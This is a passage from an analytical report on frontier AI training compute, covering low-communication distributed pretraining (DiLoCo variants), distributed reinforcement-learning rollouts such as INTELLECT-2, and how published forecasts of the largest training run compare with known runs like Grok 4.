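The penalty grows with the number of sites and shrinks as the model gets larger, so Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves with scale. Their larger runs support this less clearly, since the penalty for four sites stayed just under 0.3% between 2.4 billion and 10 billion parameters. They didn't tune the settings separately for the largest models, which may be why the penalty stopped shrinking.

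They also found that DiLoCo works well with larger batches. Their formulas give a best batch size for four sites at 10 billion parameters that is about 4.6 times the best size for ordinary training. Each site could then process about as much text per step as an entire ordinary run. If this holds for much larger models, it would help with the 23-site design's greatest weakness, its dependence on very large batches.

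### Sites that don't wait for one another

In these versions of DiLoCo, a slow or broken site still holds up the rest. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) avoids this by letting each group of chips, called a learner, train continuously. A central program collects parts of the model from whichever learners are ready, combines them and sends back the result. A learner that fails drops out and later rejoins with an up-to-date copy of the model.

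Google used eight learners to train a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. Its average score on text tests was 69.8, against 70.1 for ordinary training, and the two methods were also nearly equal on image tests. The method worked about as well for mixture-of-experts models that use 2.8 billion and 3.8 billion parameters per token. Results were worse with sixteen learners. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the average image score was 38.2 with ordinary training, 37.6 with eight learners and 33.6 with sixteen. The researchers expect larger models and longer training to narrow this gap.

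The advantage in reliability could be large. Google simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system did 88% of the useful training it would have done without failures. Ordinary training did 58% if it could drop the failed chips and continue, and 27% if it couldn't. The real experiments used only about a thousand chips, so the result depends on how well the simulation represents failures in a much larger system. A developer could also get this benefit by dividing a single campus into several learners.

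*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. Google has also mixed two generations of its chips in one run without losing quality, even though the slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest. A developer could therefore add older sites to a run without slowing down the newer ones.

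*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes the exchange between sites further by letting their copies of the model differ slightly throughout training. The results were comparable to or nearly the same as DiLoCo's, and the chips spent less time waiting.

### What each extra site costs

Sites that train separately move their copies of the model in different directions. Google found that the changes from different learners were almost at right angles. When M changes of equal length are at right angles, their average is only 1/√M as long as each one, so with 16 learners it is a quarter as long. Google corrects for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately, which helped most with 16 learners. But rescaling the average doesn't recover everything the sites would have learned by training together. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes the loss of quality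 when sites combine their work as a trade-off for DiLoCo's reduced communication.

The 2023 experiments appeared to show the opposite because each added worker brought more computing and more text. Perplexity fell from 15.18 with four workers to 14.91 with sixteen. Charles and colleagues instead divided a fixed amount of text among the sites, so their comparison is the relevant one for a developer deciding how to use a given number of chips.

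A 1% higher loss sounds small, but it can take a lot of computing to make up. From the results of Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. A developer would need 1.5 times as much to get the same model. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplied the requirement by 1.5 again, the computing needed would grow as the number of sites to the power 0.195:

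| Equal sites | Computing needed for the same model | Sites' worth of useful computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.14× | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.3× | 3.1 |
| 8 | 1.5× | 5.3 |
| 23 | 1.8× | 12.5 |

These numbers are probably too pessimistic for large models. Epoch AI measures them against DiLoCo on one site, which did better than ordinary training. At 2.4 billion parameters, training across eight sites gave a 1.1% higher loss than ordinary training, and about 25% more computing would make up the difference. Google's 2026 results suggest an even smaller penalty. But nobody has measured the penalty for 23 sites and a model with trillions of parameters.

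The penalty matters a lot to a company that can afford fast links. In the 23-site design, the data centers and chips cost $240 billion and even a high estimate puts the network at about $4 billion, so wasting 2% of the computing would cost more than the network. A developer building new campuses for one large run should therefore prefer ordinary synchronous training, unless it expects small batches or frequent failures to slow that training down. Low-communication training makes more sense for existing sites with poor connections, or for spare chips that would otherwise be idle.

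### How far the tests are from frontier runs

Google used about 3e22 FLOP to train a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. Grok 4 used roughly 17,000 times as much. Google's 12-billion-parameter run may have used more compute than the 5-billion-parameter one, but Google's post doesn't give the number of training tokens.

Some groups have trained larger models over the public internet. Prime Intellect, a company that organizes such runs, trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 on 1 trillion tokens, using about 6e22 FLOP. With DiLoCo, the machines trained for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, then spent 7 minutes synchronizing. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pretraining runs over the internet used 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP, around a thousandth of the compute used in the largest frontier runs. At the time, Covenant AI was training a 72-billion-parameter model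 over the internet.

Ordinary synchronous training would be far too slow over home internet connections. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years. Epoch AI thinks that exchanging data less often and compressing it could make even frontier-sized runs technically possible, though not efficient. It extrapolates that a run spread over 10,000 machines would need six times as much computing as a centralized one.

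Getting enough chips looks harder. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that training over the internet will catch up with the frontier this decade, although it calculates that this would take five and a half years if current trends continued. The computing used in internet training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, peaked at 2.4e18 FLOP per second, which would allow a 100-day run of 2e25 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's. An investment of about $30 billion, similar to that in Bitcoin's network, could pay for roughly 1 GW and a run of 3e27 FLOP. But large companies have little reason to train over the internet when they can build more efficient data centers.

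### Why rollouts are easier to spread

In pretraining, every site updates the model, so the sites must keep reconciling their versions. In reinforcement learning, only one group of chips, the trainer, updates the parameters. Other chips, which don't need to communicate with one another, download the current version, use it to generate rollouts, and send these back for scoring and learning.

The traffic is also very uneven. For the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, each rollout site downloads 2 TB whenever it updates to a new version of the model, but sends back only 4 GB for every billion tokens of rollouts, at 4 bytes per token. The download takes 160 seconds on a 100 Gbps link, and the site can keep generating with its old copy in the meantime.

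The sites don't have to be equal in speed or size either. Each needs enough memory to run the model, which may mean a few chips or a whole rack. If a site fails, the run loses only that site's unfinished rollouts.

### Stale weights

A rollout site that keeps working during a download is using stale weights, an older version of the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning updates the model based on its own successes and failures. If the model has changed since it wrote an answer, it might no longer make the same mistake or use the same approach, so an update based on that answer may not suit the current version.

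The mismatch grows with the delay. If the trainer updates the model every 10 minutes and accepts rollouts from two versions back, a site has roughly 20 minutes to download a version, generate answers and return them. Allowing a longer delay makes slow links easier to tolerate, but the model then trains on older data. Epoch AI reports that the rollouts in this kind of training are often two to five updates behind.

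Long tasks make it harder to avoid stale weights, even on a fast network. Some rollouts for Beam took more than six hours, and the trainer kept updating the model while they ran. The developer then has to choose between waiting for the rollouts to finish, discarding hours of computation, and training on an answer that several versions of the model helped to write.

### INTELLECT-2, a documented distributed run

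*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to improve QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Volunteers' computers around the world generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, while trusted central machines updated the model. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and generating the answers used four times as much computing as updating the model.

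The trainer sent each new version of the model to relay servers, which split it into pieces so that volunteers could start downloading before the whole file arrived. At 16 bits per parameter, the model took up 64 gigabytes, which would take about eight and a half minutes to download at 1 Gbps. Rollouts came from a version two steps behind the trainer's, so the chips could keep running during these transfers. The relays kept only the last five versions, and the trainer usually rejected rollouts from outdated ones.

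Volunteers' machines could join or leave at any time. Each machine got the current training step from a central server and generated rollouts for it. Because a volunteer could cheat by running a smaller model or stopping answers early, Prime Intellect required a record of the model's internal calculations. Trusted machines could check these records up to 100 times faster than the volunteers had produced the answers, and creating them slowed generation by about 1%. A developer that spread rollouts over its own data centers wouldn't need such checks.

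The team reports that the finished model improved on QwQ-32B. The result is good evidence that rollouts can come from hundreds of scattered machines, but the model was far smaller than a frontier model and had learned to reason before the run began. Prime Intellect trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

### What counts as one run

A run that consists mostly of rollouts can use far more chips than any one site holds. Suppose a developer uses a million H100e, with 200,000 on one campus as the trainer and 800,000 at other sites generating rollouts, a split close to Beam's ratio. At 30% utilization, the trainer performs about 1e27 FLOP in 100 days. If it trains on each rollout once, generating the rollouts adds a third as much compute, for a total of about 1.4e27 FLOP.

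Campus size then limits only the trainer, which has a fifth of the chips. If the trainer filled a campus the size of Abilene, with about 1 million H100e, the rollouts would need another 4 million elsewhere. That is more than twice what OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. For a run like this, the developer is limited more by how many chips it can spare than by the size of its largest site.

The run looks larger measured in chips than in FLOP. The rollout chips make up 80% of the million H100e but perform only a quarter of the FLOP, because they spend much of their time waiting for memory. A pretraining run on the same million H100e would perform about 5e27 FLOP, almost four times as many as this run. The rollouts' share of the FLOP rises if some of them are discarded, as in INTELLECT-2, which dropped groups of answers with equal scores because the model could learn nothing from them. But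 for rollouts to use four times as many FLOP as learning, the system would have to generate 12 tokens for every one it learned from. Epoch AI's fourfold ratio for INTELLECT-2 may therefore reflect chip time more than FLOP.

Training also becomes harder to distinguish from serving users. INTELLECT-2 generated its rollouts with vLLM, which companies also use to serve finished models. A developer could use the same chips for customers during the day and for rollouts at night, so its run fraction would change from hour to hour. An outsider who looked only at the campus with the trainer would miss most of the chips in the run.

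### Pretraining may still need large sites

Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, and pretraining is much harder to spread across many sites. DiLoCo reduces the traffic between sites, but each site must still train a complete copy of the model. For a model with trillions of parameters, this takes many chips with very fast links between them. A developer could replace one enormous campus with several large ones, but probably not with hundreds of small ones.

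Miller (2026), in *Google DiLoCo Seeks to Tap Idle Compute Across An Entire Data Center Network*, argues that distributed computing can supplement the huge clusters behind frontier models but won't replace them, because the largest models still need purpose-built sites for their most tightly connected work. The DiLoCo tests were small, which supports his caution but doesn't prove that the method would fail at larger scales.

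How much site size matters therefore depends on how a developer divides a run between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If pretraining takes most of the chip time, the size of the largest campus, or group of campuses with fast links, still limits the run. If reinforcement learning takes four fifths of the chip time, and four fifths of that is spent generating rollouts, about 64% of the run's chip time could be spread over almost any sites that can hold the model.

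## What published forecasts assume, and how they compare with known runs

Forecasters have predicted the size of the largest training run either by choosing a value for each factor in the identity or by extending a past trend. Some estimate the largest run that would be feasible if a developer wanted it and could pay for it, while others estimate the run they expect to happen.

### The forecasts, factor by factor

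Epoch AI's 2024 forecast and Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* estimate the largest training run by multiplying total computing capacity by other factors. Two 2025 Epoch AI publications, its white paper with EPRI and *AI in 2030*, mainly extrapolate the past growth of frontier training runs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the cost of the chips and servers used for the largest run, then multiplies it by the computing power a dollar buys and the length of the run.

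Agent-1 and Agent-2, in the table, are models that a fictional company trains in *AI 2027*.

| Forecast | Type | Total capacity | One developer's share | Part used for training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Feasible by 2030 | 30 GW for AI in the US | 33% | Up to 80%, on one run | 8 GW |
| Dean, Agent-1 | Expected by February 2026 | 18 million H100e | 9% | 40%, on all training | 4e27 FLOP |
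| Dean, Agent-2 | Expected by March 2027 | 38 million H100e | 14% | 36%, on all training | 2e28 FLOP |
| Epoch AI with EPRI | Expected by 2030 | Not used | Not used | Not used | 4–16 GW |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Expected by 2030 | Not used | Not used | Not used | 1e29 FLOP, 10 GW |
| Epoch AI, model counts | Expected by 2030 | Not used | Not used | Not used | $200 billion cluster |

### What would be feasible

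Epoch AI estimated that American data centers of all kinds had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024, which could grow 15% a year to about 90 GW in 2030. Uses other than AI would need about 60 GW by then, leaving the 30 GW for AI in the 2024 forecast.

The capacity available for AI is total capacity minus other uses, so a small change in either can change it a lot. Epoch AI considered growth in total capacity of 10% to 30% a year achievable. At 10%, total capacity would reach 71 GW and leave only 11 GW for AI. At 30%, it would reach 193 GW and leave 133 GW. A run that got 26% of the AI capacity (33% × 80%) would have 3 GW in the low case and 35 GW in the high case. Epoch AI's own range for a run spread over many sites is 2 to 45 GW.

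The central figure of 30 GW now looks low. In later work with EPRI, Epoch AI found it plausible that US AI data centers would exceed 50 GW by 2030. With the same two percentages, one run could draw 13 GW.

Power was one of four possible limits that Epoch AI examined:

| Limit | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across many American sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
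| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Latency sets a limit because a model must process batches one after another, and each batch takes some minimum time however many chips work on it. Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2e29 FLOP would likely be possible under all four limits. It expected power to limit runs first, followed by chips.

Epoch AI also calculated that such a run would need roughly 6 GW of power, less than the 8 GW it thought one company could obtain. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large as the one for Llama 3.1 405B, which used 27 MW. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what Llama's run used.

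Epoch AI said that whether anyone does this run would depend on developers' willingness to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, which it did not try to predict.

### What forecasters expect

The white paper with EPRI works out how fast the power for the largest run will grow. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, chips become a third more efficient each year and runs get 15% longer, power has to grow about 2.9-fold:

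4.5 ÷ (1.33 × 1.15) ≈ 2.9

This matches the upper end of Epoch AI's forecast, and the lower end is the historical rate of 2.2-fold. Over five years, the difference between the two rates compounds to a factor of four, so the forecast for 2030 ranges from 4 to 16 GW. Epoch AI did not model in detail whether power companies could supply that much, so the upper part of this "expected" range may not be feasible.

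A trend forecast also implies a share of world capacity, even if the forecaster never chooses one. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it is under way. It concludes that runs have room to keep growing four- or fivefold a year while capacity grows only 2.3-fold. The next table shows how quickly runs would use up that room if their length and utilization stayed the same.

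| Annual growth of largest run | Annual growth of world capacity | Run's share of capacity after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2.3× | 40% |
| 5× | 2.3× | 121% |
| 4× | 3× | 11% |
| 5× | 3× | 32% |

At the growth rates in *AI in 2030*, the run would need from 40% to more than 100% of the world's chips. World capacity has grown faster than 2.3-fold a year since then, which makes the forecast more plausible. But even if capacity tripled each year, a run that grew fivefold a year would end up using 32% of it, about three times the share OpenAI used for all its work at the end of 2025. The trend can continue until 2030 only if leading developers get much larger shares of world capacity, their runs get longer, or the world builds chips even faster.

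### Recomputing one row of *AI 2027*

Dean's figure for Agent-1 is easy to reproduce. The model trains from July 2025 to February 2026, about 2.1e7 seconds. Dean rates an H100 at 1e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and assumes 30% utilization in his budget:

18 million H100e × 9% × 40% = 648,000 H100e

648,000 × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.30 × 2.1e7 seconds ≈ 4e27 FLOP

(One of his charts assumes 40% utilization, which would give 5.4e27.)

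Dean's forecasts for the first two factors were close to later estimates. In April 2025, he predicted that the world would have 18 million H100e by the end of that year. Epoch AI later estimated that about 20 million had been sold and 16 million were running. He put the leading company's share of the total at 9% during Agent-1's training, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15% at the end of the year.

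The 40% is much less certain than the stock and the share, which took far more work to estimate and turned out to be roughly right. Dean calls his whole section on how companies use their computing "a best guess". OpenAI's final training runs took only about 7% of its computing budget in 2024. Using 7% instead of 40% would reduce Agent-1's training compute by a factor of almost six, to about 7e26 FLOP, which is not much more than Grok 4's.

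The two percentages measure different things, so the 7% shouldn't be read as a correction of the 40%. Dean's 40% is the share of chips used for all of a company's pretraining and post-training while Agent-1 trains, which can include failed runs and models the company never releases. Epoch AI's 7% is the share of a year's spending that went to the final runs of released models.

Each percentage has to be applied to the period it describes. If 7% is a share of the year's computing, it should be multiplied by twelve months of computing, not eight, which raises the result to 1.1e27. Another option is to use the share from a real training run, such as GPT-4.5's, which probably took about 30% of OpenAI's chips for four months.

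| Part of the company's computing | Time | Size of Agent-1's run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (Dean) | 8 months | 4.1e27 |
| 7% | 8 months | 7e26 |
| 7% | 12 months | 1.1e27 |
| 30% (GPT-4.5) | 4 months | 1.5e27 |

Dean's 40% also seems high for one model. To justify it for 2024, he describes OpenAI using 100,000 H100s for four months of pretraining and another 100,000 for two and a half months of reinforcement learning. That averages about 54,000 chips over the year, or 22% of the 250,000 he thinks the company had. In his table, he then assigns all of the company's training compute to Agent-1, although a real company usually trains several models in eight months.

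Other published figures for training's share of computing vary widely too. In its work with EPRI, Epoch AI thought AI's power use was split about equally among training, experiments and serving users. In *AI in 2030*, it found that serving users had taken 60% to 80% of computing, leaving 20% to 40% for training. Some of this variation probably reflects real differences between companies, since Meta and OpenAI, for example, have very different businesses. Much of it may come from whether a source counts experiments as training.

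Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, calculates the split between training and inference computing instead of assuming one. In the model, a planner chooses the split that gives people the most consumption over time. The result is the best split under the model's assumptions, so it can't replace data on how companies actually use their chips.

### The largest-model share

A forecaster can avoid estimating any one developer's share by working with all developers at once. The largest-model share is the fraction of all compute spent training released models in a year that goes to the largest of them:

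largest run = world's computing in a year × part used to train released models × largest-model share

In the median scenario of its model-count forecast, Epoch AI projects that all the year's training runs together will use about five times as much compute as the largest one. This implies that the largest run will use about 20% of the year's training compute.

The share depends mainly on how many other models come close to the largest. Epoch AI calls a model "near the frontier" if it used more than 10% of the compute of the largest run. Historically, the median has been three such models a year. Three models, including the largest, together use between 1.2 and 3 times the compute of the largest, so the largest accounts for between 33% and 83% of their total. If there are 11, as in Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030, the share is between 9% and 50%. If there are 56, as in its aggressive scenario,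 the share is at most about 15%. Counting smaller models would lower all these figures somewhat.

A forecast that gives the largest run anywhere from 5% to 50% of the computing used to train released models is therefore reasonably cautious, but the range is too wide to predict the size of a single run precisely. Suppose 40% of the world's AI computing in a year goes to training released models. The largest run would then get between 2% and 20% of the year's total. If the 40% later fell to 30%, it would get between 1.5% and 15%.

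These numbers are far too high for 2025. If the operational stock tripled to 16 million H100e over the year, it averaged about 9.7 million. At 30% utilization, those chips could perform about 1.8e29 FLOP. If 40% of that computing went to training, and the largest model received 5% of the training share, its run would use 3.6e27 FLOP, seven times as much as Grok 4's. If the largest model received 50% instead, its run would be about 70 times the size of Grok 4's. Either some developer did a far larger run than anyone has reported, or much less than 40% of the world's computing went to training released models.

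OpenAI's accounts support the lower training share. The five leading developers had about a third of the world's capacity on average in 2025. If they all used 7% of it on final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, those runs took about 2.3% of the world's computing, or 4.2e27 FLOP. If the largest model accounted for 20% of that, its run would be about 8e26 FLOP, within a factor of two of Grok 4. The match is partly luck, because the 7% is a share of spending and comes from one company in one year, but it is much closer than any estimate based on the 40% figure.

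Epoch AI also worked in the other direction, from the largest run to the total, to check its investment forecasts. It added the computing for all the other models it expected to that of the largest run, then calculated the power needed. The totals for 2030 were implausibly high, so it cut the cost of the largest cluster by a third in the median scenario, to about $200 billion, and by half in the aggressive one, to $1 trillion. After the change, training in the median scenario would need about 50 GW, half of the roughly 100 GW that Epoch AI expected to be available for AI worldwide.

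### How well the past predicts the share

Epoch AI found no clear trend between 2010 and 2024 in how compute was distributed among models, but the distribution varied a lot from year to year. Using the 2010 distribution instead of the 2017 one can change the predicted number of large models by up to a factor of two.

Epoch AI tested its method by making predictions from older data. Using data up to 2022, it predicted how many models would pass each of four high compute thresholds in 2024, and was off by five models on average. Using data only up to 2019, before GPT-3, it was off by 8.5. These are fairly good results for such a simple method. But the test covered only the number of models above each threshold, and a forecast could get those counts right and still be wrong about the largest run. Epoch AI also extended the trend in training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment.

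The historical shares also depend on which models are in the database. Epoch AI includes a model if, for example, it set a record, had many users or was widely cited. In May 2025 it knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 1e23 FLOP. Of these, 156 met its criteria, and 84 of those had a specific estimate of training compute.

Small missing models hardly affect the largest-model share. If the 240 models without an entry averaged 1e24 FLOP, they would add less than half of Grok 4's training compute to the total. Missing large models could change the share much more. If the database shows a largest run of 5e26 FLOP and a total of 2.5e27, the recorded share is 20%. With one secret run of 2e27 FLOP, the true share would be 44%. With ten secret runs of 2.5e26 FLOP each instead, it would be 10%.

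### The record of known runs

GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2e25 FLOP. Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimate above 1e26, and Grok 4 reached about 5e26 that July. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the largest known training run grew 25-fold in 28 months, or about fourfold a year. xAI trained both Grok models, which may have the highest estimates because outsiders know more about xAI's chips than about its rivals'.

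In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. By October, no documented estimate had appeared for any closed frontier model released that year. Reflection AI's Beam may have the best publicly documented training run of 2026, but its pretraining used about 150 times less compute than Grok 4.

Some older estimates are also unreliable. In its list of models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI rates many entries as low-precision. It estimated 1.6e25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores, because Anthropic hadn't disclosed enough for a direct calculation. This method assumes that models with similar scores took similar amounts of compute to train, so it will overestimate the run if a developer has found a more efficient way to train, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5.

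The table shows how fast the largest run would have to grow to match each forecast, starting from Grok 4's release in July 2025. In the last two rows, "by 2030" means January 2030.

| Forecast | Size (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, February 2026 | 4e27 | 8× | 35× |
| Agent-2, March 2027 | 2e28 | 40× | 9× |
| *AI in 2030* | 1e29 | 200× | 3.2× |
| Feasible run in the 2024 forecast | 2e29 | 400× | 3.8× |

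*AI 2027* requires much faster growth than the historical fivefold. That alone doesn't prove it wrong, because Grok 4 may not have been the largest run even in July 2025. OpenAI also had enough chips for a run of Agent-1's size, which would have taken roughly a quarter of its fleet for the eight months, using 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilization. Nobody outside the company can check whether it did such a run.

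The forecasts for 2030 are easier to reconcile with the record, as both need slower growth than the trend since 2020. Suppose no developer had beaten Grok 4 by October 2026. The largest run could still reach 1e29 by January 2030 if it then grew about fivefold a year. (*AI in 2030* describes its 1e29 as a thousand times the compute of the largest models of the day. Compared with Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 4, it is 200 times.)

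Without figures for 2026, it is impossible to say whether the largest run has kept growing. If it has grown fivefold per year since Grok 4, it reached almost 5e27 FLOP by late 2026. If developers instead used their new chips for experiments, serving users and training smaller models, it could still be close to 5e26 FLOP. The growth in developers' fleets is consistent with both possibilities. The missing figures also make it impossible to tell whether developers have raised their run fractions since GPT-4.5, or whether the 7% from 2024 still applies to any of them.

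Epoch AI's median forecast was about 30 notable models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one. We can't check this forecast by counting models without knowing which closed models passed the threshold.

### Which factor matters most

OpenAI at the end of 2025 is a useful test case because its fleet is fairly well known. If it put 15% of its 1.74 million H100e on one run for 100 days at 30% utilization, the run would use about 1.3e27 FLOP. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

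| Factor | Low and high values | Size of run (FLOP) | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run fraction | 5% and 50% | 4.5e26 to 4.5e27 | 10 |
| Run length | 60 and 260 days | 8.0e26 to 3.5e27 | 4.3 |
| Utilization | 8.5% and 35% | 3.8e26 to 1.6e27 | 4.1 |
| Fleet | 1.25 and 2.19 million H100e | 9.6e26 to 1.7e27 | 1.8 |

The fleet range is Epoch AI's 90% interval. The other ranges involve more judgment. The low end for run length is about two months, the duration at which frontier training had stabilized according to reports cited by Epoch AI. The high end is the economic limit of about eight and a half months. For utilization, the low end is for a run that is mostly reinforcement learning, and the high end is for efficient pretraining.

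The run would use about 5e25 FLOP if every factor took its lowest value, and 1.7e28, about 310 times as much, if every factor took its highest. All four are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If they vary independently, adding the squares of their logarithmic ranges gives a combined range of about 23-fold, from 2e26 to a little under 5e27 FLOP. The run fraction accounts for slightly more than half of that uncertainty, run length and utilization for a little over a fifth each, and the fleet for only 3%.

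The factors aren't fully independent. A run that is mostly reinforcement learning has low utilization, but it can spread its rollouts over many sites and so use a larger part of the fleet. A very long run keeps chips from other work, which is a reason to give it fewer. Both effects would make the combined range somewhat narrower. Campus size matters only near the top of the range. Half of OpenAI's fleet was 870,000 H100e, more than twice what its largest recorded site held.

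The table omits the world stock and the developer's share because the fleet combines them. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's fleet from the company's power and spending, so an error in the count of the world's chips doesn't affect that estimate. A forecaster who starts from the world stock also needs the developer's share, based on the same estimate of the stock.

The relative importance of these factors changes over several years, because small errors in growth rates compound. If the world's stock grows 3.3-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold, after four years it will be more than four times as large as it would have been at the slower rate. Whether a leading developer's share stays near 11% or rises to 40% could make almost as much difference. For a 2030 forecast, the stock's growth rate and the developer's share matter about as much as run length and utilization do today, though the run fraction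 could still matter more than either.

Epoch AI's model-count forecast represents all of these choices with a single quantity, the amount a developer invests in the largest run. It estimates that uncertainty about chip efficiency and training time spans a factor of 3 to 10, and that uncertainty about investment in 2030 spans a factor of about 300. Its scenarios for that year span only a factor of 33, from $30 billion to $1 trillion, but investment is still the largest uncertainty.

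### Runs that developers choose not to do

In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, spending hits a limit because developers finish the clusters they have already started, find the resulting models disappointing, and stop building larger clusters for single runs. The limit doesn't come from a shortage of chips or power, so the world's stock of chips could keep growing quickly, with the new chips serving users.

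Something like this happened on a small scale after GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people saw the model as a disappointment and that it reinforced doubts within AI companies about ever larger pretraining runs. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 even though the company had far more chips by then, which a forecast based only on feasibility would have missed.

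The smaller run may not have been a lasting change. Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to give developers a reason to keep increasing training compute four- to fivefold a year. But it acknowledged that a limit on run length could slow that growth rather than lead developers to build larger clusters.

Developers can also hold back a run, as OpenAI did with its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August 2026. A delay of a few weeks has little effect on a long-range forecast, because the largest run grows by about 14% a month at fivefold annual growth, while the run fraction is uncertain by a factor of ten. But if every leading developer held back its largest run for a year, the record would be a fifth of what the trend predicts, even if the world's stock of chips had tripled that year.
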